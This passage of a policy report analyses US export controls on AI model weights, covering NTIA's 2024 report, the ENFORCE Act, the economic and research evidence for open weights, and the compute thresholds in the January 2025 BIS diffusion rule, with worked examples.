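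Officials would also keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have at least one warning indicator, a threshold and possible responses. As a hypothetical example, officials might track how much a leading closed model improves novices' performance on laboratory planning tasks. If the improvement passed the threshold, they would consider stopping developers from publishing the weights of models with the same ability.

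The second step was to evaluate the evidence against the thresholds. An important quantity was the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. Officials would have to act within that period, because an open-weight model with the capability may be impossible to remove from circulation. A six-month runway would not help much if writing a rule took a year.

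NTIA accepted training operations and parameter counts only as a first filter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only the larger model was big enough to meet the order's definition. The agency listed other factors to consider, including a model's training data, its number of users and its measured performance on particular tasks.

The third step was to act, though crossing a threshold would not automatically lead to a restriction. NTIA thought the government should consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, and it wanted significant evidence before any limit on access. The government might then limit the public to hosted access, or in an extreme case forbid even that. Alternatively, it might leave the weights unrestricted and address the harm elsewhere, for instance by controlling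 the physical materials needed for a weapon or improving email filters.

The plan left the hard part, setting the thresholds, for the government to do later. Without numerical thresholds, two officials could disagree about whether the same test result called for action. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### What NTIA wrote about export controls

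Export controls took up a small part of the report. NTIA listed "controls on the exports of widely available model weights" as one form a restriction could take. It suggested that existing law might already allow limits on access and named the Export Administration Act, which Congress had already replaced with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. It did not examine legal authority in detail. In a footnote, it said that a restriction based on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges.

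In autumn 2024, Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) summarised NTIA's advice as not to restrict exports of current open-weight models. That is correct, but NTIA advised more broadly against any restriction on the models' wide availability, at home or abroad.

NTIA's report also provides little direct support for controlling closed weights. The order had asked about open models, and NTIA used closed ones mainly for comparison. Its finding that the case against open weights was unproven does not show that exporting closed weights is more dangerous. NTIA considered closed models safer in several respects, such as the ability to monitor users and respond to misuse.

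### Why Commerce was looking at closed models

In May 2024, two months before NTIA published, Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) reported that Commerce was considering export controls on the most advanced closed models. Its unnamed sources said the agency was far from a finished proposal. Officials might borrow the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. No existing model was thought to have reached it, so the control would probably have applied only to future models, though the research institute Epoch AI considered Google's Gemini Ultra close. One source said Commerce might combine a lower threshold with other factors, such as whether a model could design proteins useful for a biological weapon.

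A later version of the story in the Taipei Times (2024) named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the likely targets. The Chinese embassy condemned the idea as economic coercion.

Commerce seems to have started with a wider range of options. Reuters reported that Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export policy, had said in December 2023 that his agency was looking at ways to regulate exports of open-source language models. The civil society letter to NTIA quotes him with some words left out, and in that version he mentions discussions about large language models without saying which kind. By May, the plan that Reuters described left out open models.

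Concentrating on closed models made some sense because they included the most capable ones, and an American company could sell a copy of such a model to almost anyone abroad without asking the government. (Eitel notes that existing rules could already block sales that would help someone develop weapons.) Closed weights were also easier to regulate, which may have mattered as much as the risk. A second Reuters story, *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024), reported that existing law made it much more difficult for Commerce to regulate exports of open models.

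Tim Fist of CNAS told Reuters that the computing threshold was a good temporary measure, but he expected regulators to struggle to define which closed models to control. He estimated that China was only about two years behind the United States.

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Eitel noted that the proposal did not distinguish open models from closed ones. Although it was a reporting requirement and not an export control, it would have given BIS the information it needed to decide which models of either kind to restrict.

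### The ENFORCE Act

Two House members from each party introduced a bill on 8 May 2024 to strengthen BIS's legal position. Reuters reported that Biden administration officials had helped draft it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), the bill was needed because BIS could block exports of advanced chips but lacked clear legal authority over the AI systems that ran on them.

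As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the *ENFORCE Act* (2024) would have let the President require a licence, administered by BIS, to export "covered" AI systems. The bill's definition of an AI system expressly included model weights. A system was covered if it had capabilities that posed a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to have them. Commerce would have had a year to replace this interim definition of "covered" with a permanent one.

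The bill would also have let the government require Americans, wherever they are, to get a licence for activities that support the development or use of a covered system, or for services relating to one. The committee gave the example of requiring AI companies to carry out security checks before they collaborate with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. The wording was broad enough that BIS might have tried to apply it to hosted access.

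The bill had no exemption for open-weight models. It allowed licence requirements for covered systems "including items that are not subject to control" under the existing statute. Read literally, this could include published weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects informational materials, except for certain exports controlled under the old 1979 statute, and another clause of the bill would have replaced the reference to that statute with one to the 2018 Act. The committee presented this as an update to an outdated citation, while Reuters reported that it would remove obstacles to regulating exports of open-source AI. Both descriptions are fair, because the citation was out of date and correcting it would have made it harder to claim the protection for weights that BIS had chosen to control.

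The day before the committee voted, the ACLU (2024) and three other groups warned in a letter that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. They doubted that the exclusion for published software would help, because many "open" models come with restrictions, though this worry applies mainly to licences that limit redistribution. They also objected that the definition of a covered system gave weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control only as examples, leaving officials free to add other dangers. Because the bill covered source code as well as weights, it was also open to challenge under the First Amendment protection that the Sixth Circuit had recognised in *Junger*. The groups proposed that Congress tell BIS, in the bill or in a committee report, to ensure the exclusion covered open AI systems.

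The software industry objected to licensing AI models of any kind. SIIA, in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), argued that licences would delay American releases and give an opportunity to foreign companies with weaker safety practices. It wanted Congress to wait for the reporting system under Biden's order to mature. Less convincingly, it claimed that models are unsuited to licensing because they are "constantly learning and adapting", but a weights file does not change until someone trains it further. Developers do release new versions often, so requiring a separate licence for each could create a real paperwork burden.

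Supporters emphasised that the bill itself restricted nothing and only settled that BIS's authority extended to the weights of covered systems, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the bill's lead sponsor, said in the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024) that it would let BIS control closed systems without "affecting open-source models".

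The bill as introduced did not hold BIS to that. McCaul was describing how he expected the agency to use its new powers, and a later administration could have used them differently.

The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May. Akin Gump's *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions* reported that McCaul's bill was then filed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the amendment did not become law. The AI provisions that Congress passed in December mostly directed defence agencies to start pilot programmes, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). FastDemocracy's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists the committee vote as the last action on McCaul's bill, which died when that Congress ended in January 2025. BIS issued its rule on closed weights the same month, relying on the 2018 Act that McCaul's committee had considered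 too unclear for the purpose.

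## How strong is the evidence that open weights bring economic and research benefits?

Open weights clearly help researchers. Hundreds of published papers describe experiments that would have been impossible without them. The economic evidence is weaker. Open-weight models cost far less to use than closed ones, but the best-known estimate of the savings, about $25 billion a year, is of what customers could have saved by switching. The same researchers estimate that open models were actually saving customers between $0.35 billion and $1.23 billion a year.

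### Lower prices

Anyone with enough hardware can sell hosted access to an open-weight model, so several companies often compete to offer the same one. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied this competition in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using usage and price data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI providers. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered OpenAI's closed GPT-5. Five channels sold Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price.

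Weighted by usage, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while open models cost $0.23, or 87% less. The open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

The price gap was measured directly, but its cause is less certain. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition among sellers, yet the number of sellers was only weakly correlated with an open model's price (−0.23). Some of the gap may exist because the open models people choose are smaller and need less computing power.

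Token prices also overstate the saving when a model uses more tokens to finish a job. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 produced long outputs, and running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 compared with $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only 29%. K3 was also less than half as fast.

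Buyers who want the best results often have to pay for a closed model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares cost and accuracy and finds that open models did best at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for decisions about cancer treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than the open-weight GLM-5.1, at 5.5 times the cost. However, the more cautious open models had hard-failure rates of 4% to 8%, compared with about 21% for the most aggressive closed ones, so a higher total score doesn't necessarily make a model the better choice for a hospital.

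### How the $25 billion estimate works

Nagle and Yue studied how much customers spend on closed models when a better and cheaper open one exists. Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though Qwen scored higher on the GPQA benchmark (0.75 against 0.67) and cost less per million tokens ($0.18 against $2.00).

For each week from June to August 2025, the two economists took every closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open one that scored higher and cost less. When they found one, they calculated what customers would have paid if they had moved all their usage to it. In the middle estimate, total spending would have fallen by 70.6%.

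They then applied that percentage to the whole market for access through programming interfaces. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated spending of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue extended this along an exponential growth curve to get $35.1 billion for the full year:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

The growth curve has a large effect on the estimate because it implies spending of $26.5 billion in the second half of the year, about three times as much as in the first. If spending had stayed level, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the saving about $12.1 billion. The economists' two other methods gave larger estimates of the market, and their full range of estimated savings is $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. All of these figures assume that OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of the market or less, resembles the rest of it.

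The most important assumption is that customers care only about price and test scores, though Nagle and Yue do not believe this. They interpret the $24.8 billion as a rough measure of everything else that keeps people with closed models, including the cost of switching, legal accountability, security worries and ignorance of the alternatives. A bank that pays extra because the provider accepts liability would not save the whole difference by switching. Customers could also get some of the saving from newer, cheaper closed models. What customers saved would mostly be revenue that closed developers lost, so the figure is not a net gain to the economy.

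Nagle and Yue estimated the benefit that customers already received from open models by calculating what users would pay if those models disappeared and each user switched to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion across the market. This estimate could be much too low, because they left out models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines and assumed that closed developers would not raise prices once they no longer had to compete with open models.

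Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The data and method are clear enough for readers to judge, but other evidence in this area also comes from interested parties. Meta, which develops Llama, commissioned the work behind the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025).

### Adoption and growth since 2025

The estimate of actual savings is probably out of date. In January 2026, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI still accounted for 62% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Taboga. By July their share was 23%. The other 77% included closed models from other developers as well as open models. OpenRouter makes switching models unusually easy, so its customers may have moved sooner than most.

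Some companies have reported large savings. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes a wider shift to cheaper Chinese models that began before K3 came out.

Other savings have not yet been demonstrated. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to turn mathematics textbooks into proofs that a computer can check. One 13-hour run cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost roughly $70,000, so the researchers have begun testing open-weight models. In a first trial, a DeepSeek model and a closed OpenAI model both produced substantial proofs that passed the check, but the researchers have not yet shown that they can convert a whole book for less money.

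The evidence on economic growth is even thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours a middle course on open weights, acknowledges that specific studies of their economic impact are limited. It relies instead on comparisons, citing for example an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. But most software costs almost nothing to run once written, whereas a large AI model needs expensive chips for every answer, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out. Free weights therefore remove only part of the cost of using a model.

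### Which research needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned well-known open models and found 258 that needed the weights. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined a model's internal workings and 27% compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. Many papers did more than one of these. The study also looked at 137 papers that used closed models, and almost all of them only sent prompts and studied the answers.

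The papers that Miller and colleagues counted show what researchers would lose without weights, but the counts don't measure what share of AI research needs them, because the team deliberately left out papers that only prompted open models. In one paper, researchers altered images to make a model give answers they had chosen, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. Designing that kind of attack relies on knowing the model's internal calculations. Another team invented a cheaper form of fine-tuning and tested it on GPT-2, an early open-weight model from OpenAI. Other papers have cited that work more than 4,000 times.

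In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which conclusions each kind of access can support. The table combines their answers with Miller and colleagues' findings on fine-tuning.

| Aim of the study | Is hosted access enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task | Yes | Yes |
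| Generate solutions that people can check, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if the exact version stays available | Yes |
| Compare models with each other | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Test a new method of fine-tuning | Rarely, because providers offer only limited options | Yes |
| Trace how a model produces its answers | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

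Hosted access complicates even simple tests because providers change and withdraw their models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test in which scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same OpenAI models. Providers may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so researchers can't tell whether the model or the surrounding software produced a result.

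For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues searched 74,029 computational linguistics papers for the models used and matched these to the providers' retirement dates. Closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appeared in 20,575 papers. By June 2026, 34% of those papers relied on at least one model that its provider had shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these companies had been shut down, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service.

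A researcher who keeps a copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem. But providers of closed models could solve much of it by keeping old versions available and labelling them properly, so reproducible testing is a weaker argument for open weights than the study of a model's internal workings.

### Most of this research uses small models

The models researchers use most are smaller than the ones that worry export officials. In the papers Dong and colleagues studied, models with 7 or 8 billion weights accounted for 44% of mentions of open-weight models of known size. The most downloaded models are even smaller. According to the technology analyst firm theCUBE Research, models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads of models of known size, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1%.

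A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. A control on open models above that threshold would not affect most current research, but that research also provides little evidence about what scientists would gain from open weights for the largest models.

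There is some reason to think safety researchers would gain from open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most advanced of its time. Results from a small model may not hold for a much larger one, so safety researchers have a particular interest in large releases.

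Large open models are less useful to people without the hardware to run them. Dong and colleagues found that countries where researchers used open-weight models more tended to be richer, although advocates often present open weights as a help to poorer institutions. A 10-percentage-point higher share of open-weight use was associated with 20% to 33% higher GDP per person, depending on the year. Closed-model use was less closely tied to wealth, perhaps because researchers can pay for hosted access without buying chips. These are only correlations, but they suggest that free weights do not remove the main barrier for poorer countries.

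### What weights alone do not supply

Casper and colleagues, writing in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, describe how missing information about training holds back safety work. One promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Several teams found that this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological threats. But another study judged one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

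Developers often do not disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to filter it, which makes it harder to explain why the results differ. Casper and colleagues conclude that the field needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Developers have, however, become less open about training data. Models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

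Casper and colleagues also note that it is hard to find out who uses an open-weight model and for what, which makes it hard to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. This is one reason the economic studies depend heavily on data from OpenRouter.

### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, raised this objection the day after Moonshot announced K3. In a post that onusoz (2026) republished in full, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex" (spending on things like chips and data centres). He also predicted that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service.

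Ball did not explain how the deterrent would work, but *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives two mechanisms. Good free models force closed developers to accept lower profit margins, which leaves them less money to spend on the next model. Investors also expect these companies to be worth less in the long run, so they invest less. The article accepts that this would slow the most advanced work but argues that open models are still good for society, because they spread AI more widely and leave more time to deal with its dangers.

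In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply for the think tank International Center for Law and Economics, Stout (2026) argues that cheap models shift profits to other parts of the industry, much as the free operating system Linux became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. In his view, customers will pay for the most advanced models if they still want them, and if they don't, the extra ability isn't worth the price to them. He also rejects the prediction that the state will provide models, since private companies and volunteers already supply plenty of free software.

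Stout's reply works well against the claim about communism, but less well against the claim about investment. Suppose one company spends $1 billion on a new model, and a rival reproduces most of its abilities for $100 million by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Customers might switch to the rival's model, even though it would not exist without the first company's spending. The first company might then not build its next model, even though customers would have valued it. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* raises this possibility, and says open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp" if the claims about distillation are true.

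Stout would have developers detect and block distillation, since they can see the accounts and the pattern of requests. Targeting distillation seems better than targeting open weights, because a rival that kept its own model closed could copy in the same way.

Distillation, or training one model to imitate another, may also have limits. Taboga explains that the imitator does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in a 100-step task is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The original model might correct such an error, but the imitator may not. Taboga still regards the effectiveness of distillation as an open question.

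So far, investment has not collapsed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly forty-fold, although their share fell. Quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. These figures rule out the most dramatic version of Ball's claim, but open competition may still have reduced investment modestly, because nobody knows how much companies would have invested without it.

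Share price movements are also inconclusive. Nvidia's shares fell 17% when investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but Taboga attributes this mainly to reports that the model had been cheap to train. When K3 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% and those of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu fell 35%. Other news was also moving markets on both occasions.

### Who benefits when the models are Chinese?

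Low prices benefit whoever uses the model. An American company can run Chinese weights on American servers and pay an American hosting firm, without sending the developer any money or data. Most of the losses fall on closed developers, the largest of which are American.

In Nagle and Yue's data, the open models that beat closed ones on both price and quality were mostly Chinese, with OpenAI's gpt-oss as an exception. Most of the estimated $24.8 billion in potential savings therefore came from models that Chinese companies published, so the estimate is weak evidence for the value of leaving American weights uncontrolled.

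The recent growth in research use also comes largely from Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 scientific papers that used language models. Among papers that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight family in the first half of 2026, and about 60% of those used a Chinese one. Use of Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of such papers in 2025 to 8.6%.

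Researchers at Chinese institutions account for much of this. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37% of their papers used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% of papers with no apparent link to China. They were slightly less likely than other researchers to use open-weight models from elsewhere, which suggests that they weren't choosing models for openness alone. Dunivin concludes that scientists choose models based on price, performance, language and local support.

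Chinese developers gain users, feedback and influence by giving their models away. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to a developer, so companies must be counting on later rewards. NTIA had hoped that the United States would gain influence from American open models, but much of that influence goes to China when the leading open models are Chinese.

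To judge the exemption for American weights, officials would need to know what users would lose if only American developers stopped publishing their weights. The studies of price and adoption do not measure that loss separately. Many businesses could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek at little extra cost. The loss would be greater for organisations that cannot use Chinese models, such as Australian federal agencies, which have had to keep DeepSeek's products off their systems since February 2025.

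## How did the January 2025 rule separate closed weights from open ones?

The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations unless someone had published the weights. BIS excluded open-weight models for three reasons: it knew of none trained with that much compute, it considered the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and it judged that "for now" their benefits outweighed their risks.

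The control was meant for future models. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not believe any existing model met the criteria. In the official text, BIS wrote only that it knew of no *open-weight* model above the threshold. But *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, also concluded that existing models would be unaffected, because the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced ones.

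BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Companies had until 15 May to send comments and to start complying. Much of the rule dealt with advanced chips, including quotas on most countries' imports of them.

### Why BIS controlled closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started from a February 2024 assessment in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that AI models could support military systems and cyberattacks, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and help governments carry out mass surveillance. BIS added, without citing test results, that technical experts across the government expected models trained with 10^26 operations to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that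 threaten national security.

BIS thought a lower threshold would be ineffective. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign developers offered models of similar size.

BIS believed that every copy of advanced weights stored abroad made theft more likely, even in an allied country with strong export controls. But it accepted that U.S. developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, so that people had time to understand the risks and develop safeguards before the weights were available everywhere.

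### Why it left open weights alone

BIS justified the exemption partly as its "general practice", since its regulations already excluded most published material, and partly on policy grounds.

The best open-weight models were trained with less computing power than the best closed ones, and they lacked the secret algorithms that let closed developers get better performance from each operation. BIS also cited benefits for safety researchers, small companies and outside testers, much like those NTIA had described. It added the example of foreign-language translation, where small companies had used open-weight models to build many of the best applications.

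Far fewer people could use closed weights than open ones. BIS listed the possible users of closed weights as the original developer, anyone who negotiated access with a developer or deployer, and anyone who stole the weights. Controlling closed weights would therefore inconvenience few legitimate users, especially since the rule did not restrict hosted access.

These points are sensible, but they don't quite justify the exemption. If no open-weight model had reached 10^26 operations, a control that applied equally to open and closed weights above that threshold would not have affected any existing open-weight model, and the translation companies and safety researchers could have carried on as before. The exemption mattered only for larger open-weight models that nobody had yet published. BIS offered no evidence about the benefits or risks of those models, and it did not quantify the benefits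 of existing ones.

BIS could have made a better argument for exempting future models. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and the prospect of needing a licence to publish might have discouraged them from planning open releases. A licence requirement for publication could also have been challenged under the First Amendment.

BIS described its judgement as provisional, saying that the benefits of open weights "currently" outweighed the risks and that it was "not today" imposing controls on them. It promised to continue the monitoring that NTIA had recommended and to consider how to respond if the risks increased. But it left out the hard part of NTIA's plan by not naming any test result or level of capability that would end the exemption.

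The threshold was also provisional. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, said the controls would "initially" apply at 10^26 operations.

### What counts towards 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covers a model's "parameters", which it defines as any values the model learns during training. To see whether a model reaches the threshold, its developer adds up the operations in the original training and in all later training, including fine-tuning. Operations used to collect and prepare the data do not count.

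The Bureau of Industry and Security used a very simple model to explain the usual figure of six training operations per weight for each piece of data. Running the data through the model takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how the weight should change takes another four. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold.

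The count can also include operations from other models. Developers often train a model on text that a larger model generated. If more than 10% of the training operations use unpublished data from a single model, the developer must add the operations that model used to generate the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add all the operations used to train it.

Suppose a company trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on private data from its own large closed model. Training the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and generating the data took 10^24. The small model's official count is:

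3 × 10^25 + 10^24 + 2 × 10^26 = 2.31 × 10^26

The small model exceeds the threshold even though its own training used less than a third of the permitted amount. Its count would have been only 3.1 × 10^25 if the large model had been open-weight. The rule treated a model that learned from an open-weight model much more leniently than one that learned from a closed model.

Developers do not count the same operation twice. If several closed models generated the data, only the training of the largest one counts.

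### When a stronger open-weight model frees a closed one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw no point in guarding a closed model if people could download a better one, because anyone planning an attack would use the open-weight model instead. According to its press release, closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model would be exempt from the control even if their training exceeded 10^26 operations.

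The regulation uses a more roundabout test, set out in Note 2 of the entry. The test starts with the most advanced published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The next step is to work out how many operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient *published* methods. ECCN 4E091 does not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

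The open-model figure is not supposed to fall when training methods improve. Otherwise, a research paper showing how to train the same model with half the computation could bring closed models back under export controls after their developers had started exporting them.

To claim this exclusion, a company could use guidance from BIS, or technical opinions from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had published any. Otherwise, it could ask BIS to classify the model. It could not rely on its own benchmark results.

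The test counts operations, so it can go wrong in either direction. A closed developer with very efficient secret methods might build a model much better than any open-weight one while using fewer operations than the open-model figure, and the control would not cover that model's weights.

The opposite error could happen if someone published a powerful model that took little compute to train. Suppose the open-model figure for this model was 8 × 10^25. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would stay under control even if it was worse than the open one, because it took more operations than the figure. That contradicts the press release. The exclusion has no effect until the open-model figure exceeds 10^26, since models trained with fewer operations are already outside the entry.

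### Closed models built on open ones

BIS recognised that people who download an open-weight model often need to train it further for their own purposes. It did not want a little extra training to bring the result under control. Note 1 of the entry therefore excludes a closed model derived from published weights unless the additional training exceeds the higher of two limits:

1. 2.5 × 10^25 operations
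2. 25% of the open-model figure in Note 2

The fixed limit applies until the open-model figure passes 10^26. After that, a quarter of the figure is larger and becomes the limit.

Published accounts of this test differ. BIS's own explanation at the front of the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 operations. WilmerHale gives the limits as 10^25 operations or 10%. Perkins Coie and an article in the National Law Review both give the correct fixed limit but apply the 25% to a different quantity than the rule does.

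Suppose the most advanced open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the open-model figure is 1.6 × 10^26 because newer published methods are more efficient. A company downloads this model, trains it further and keeps the new weights private.

| Version of the test | Percentage limit | Extra training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Note 1 of the entry | 25% of the open-model figure | 4 × 10^25 |
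| BIS's explanation | 25% of the open-model figure | 4 × 10^25 |
| National Law Review | 25% of the operations used to train the best open-weight model | 5 × 10^25 |
| Perkins Coie | 25% of "total training" operations | About 6.7 × 10^25, if the total is for the finished model |
| WilmerHale | 10% of training operations | 2 × 10^25, if measured against the open-weight model's training |

If the company used 4.5 × 10^25 extra operations, the control would apply under the official test, but a company relying on the National Law Review or Perkins Coie version would conclude that it was free to export. The wording of Note 1 is the law, and while BIS's explanation helps to interpret the entry, it can't replace a number that the entry states clearly.

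### Three worked cases

The California company from the earlier example has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If it built the model from scratch and the open-model figure is 5 × 10^25, ECCN 4E091 covers the weights. The model is above the threshold, and nobody has published its weights. Note 1 does not exclude it because it is not derived from an open model, and Note 2 does not exclude it because it took more operations than the open-model figure.

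A year later, another developer publishes the weights of a stronger model, and BIS guidance puts the new open-model figure at 3 × 10^26 operations. The California model took fewer operations to train, so the company can now export its private weights without a licence under 4E091. It must still check the separate controls on dangerous uses and users. If the new open-weight model had taken less compute to train and had raised the figure only to 8 × 10^25, the company's weights would have remained under control.

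In the third case, a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, at a time when the open-model figure is also 9 × 10^25. A quarter of that is 2.25 × 10^25, so the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 is the higher one. If the company adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the new model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the main threshold, but Note 1 excludes the model. If the company adds 3 × 10^25 instead, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the control applies.

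A model that exceeds the limit in Note 1 is not necessarily controlled. If the company had started with an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and added 3 × 10^25, the total of 8 × 10^25 would have been too low for the entry to cover the result, however much the extra training had improved the model.

### Who needed a licence?

The licence requirement applied worldwide, even to close allies. BIS classed it as a "regional stability" control and also applied an anti-terrorism control to a few countries.

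Some deemed exports were exempt from the requirement. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 other listed countries and territories could share controlled weights with its permanent regular employees of any nationality. An Indian engineer on the California company's permanent staff could therefore work with the weights without a licence, but a visiting researcher might not qualify.

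The only exception available for weights was AIA, which covered companies based in the listed countries and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of them. It did not cover recipients in Macau or in countries under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The facility storing the weights had to meet the rule's security conditions.

The exception depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where its servers were. A French company could use it to receive weights at its data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not use it to receive them at a data centre in France. The list left out several countries with close ties to the United States, including Poland, Israel and Singapore.

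An exporter who could not use the exception had to apply for a licence. Disagreement over how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would judge applications comes from an inconsistency in the official document. In it, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application, then wrote one page later that it would presume approval for the listed countries and denial elsewhere. The regulation itself contains only a presumption of denial, which applies according to where the recipient is headquartered, not the destination.

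| Recipient of the weights | Can the exporter use AIA? | Presumption in the regulation | Presumption in BIS's country-by-country explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company, in France | Yes, if secure | None stated | Approval |
| French company, in Brazil | Yes, if secure | None stated | Denial |
| Brazilian company, in France | No | Denial | Approval |
| U.S. company's office in China | No | None stated | Denial |
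| Brazilian company, in Brazil | No | Denial | Denial |

Where the regulation states a presumption, it is a better guide than BIS's explanation, so the Brazilian company in France should have expected a refusal. In the other rows, an exporter would have had to rely on the explanation or ask BIS. BIS would probably have approved few transfers to China under any version. For allied companies, the confusion mattered mainly if they could not meet the security conditions, since they could otherwise use License Exception AIA without applying for a license.

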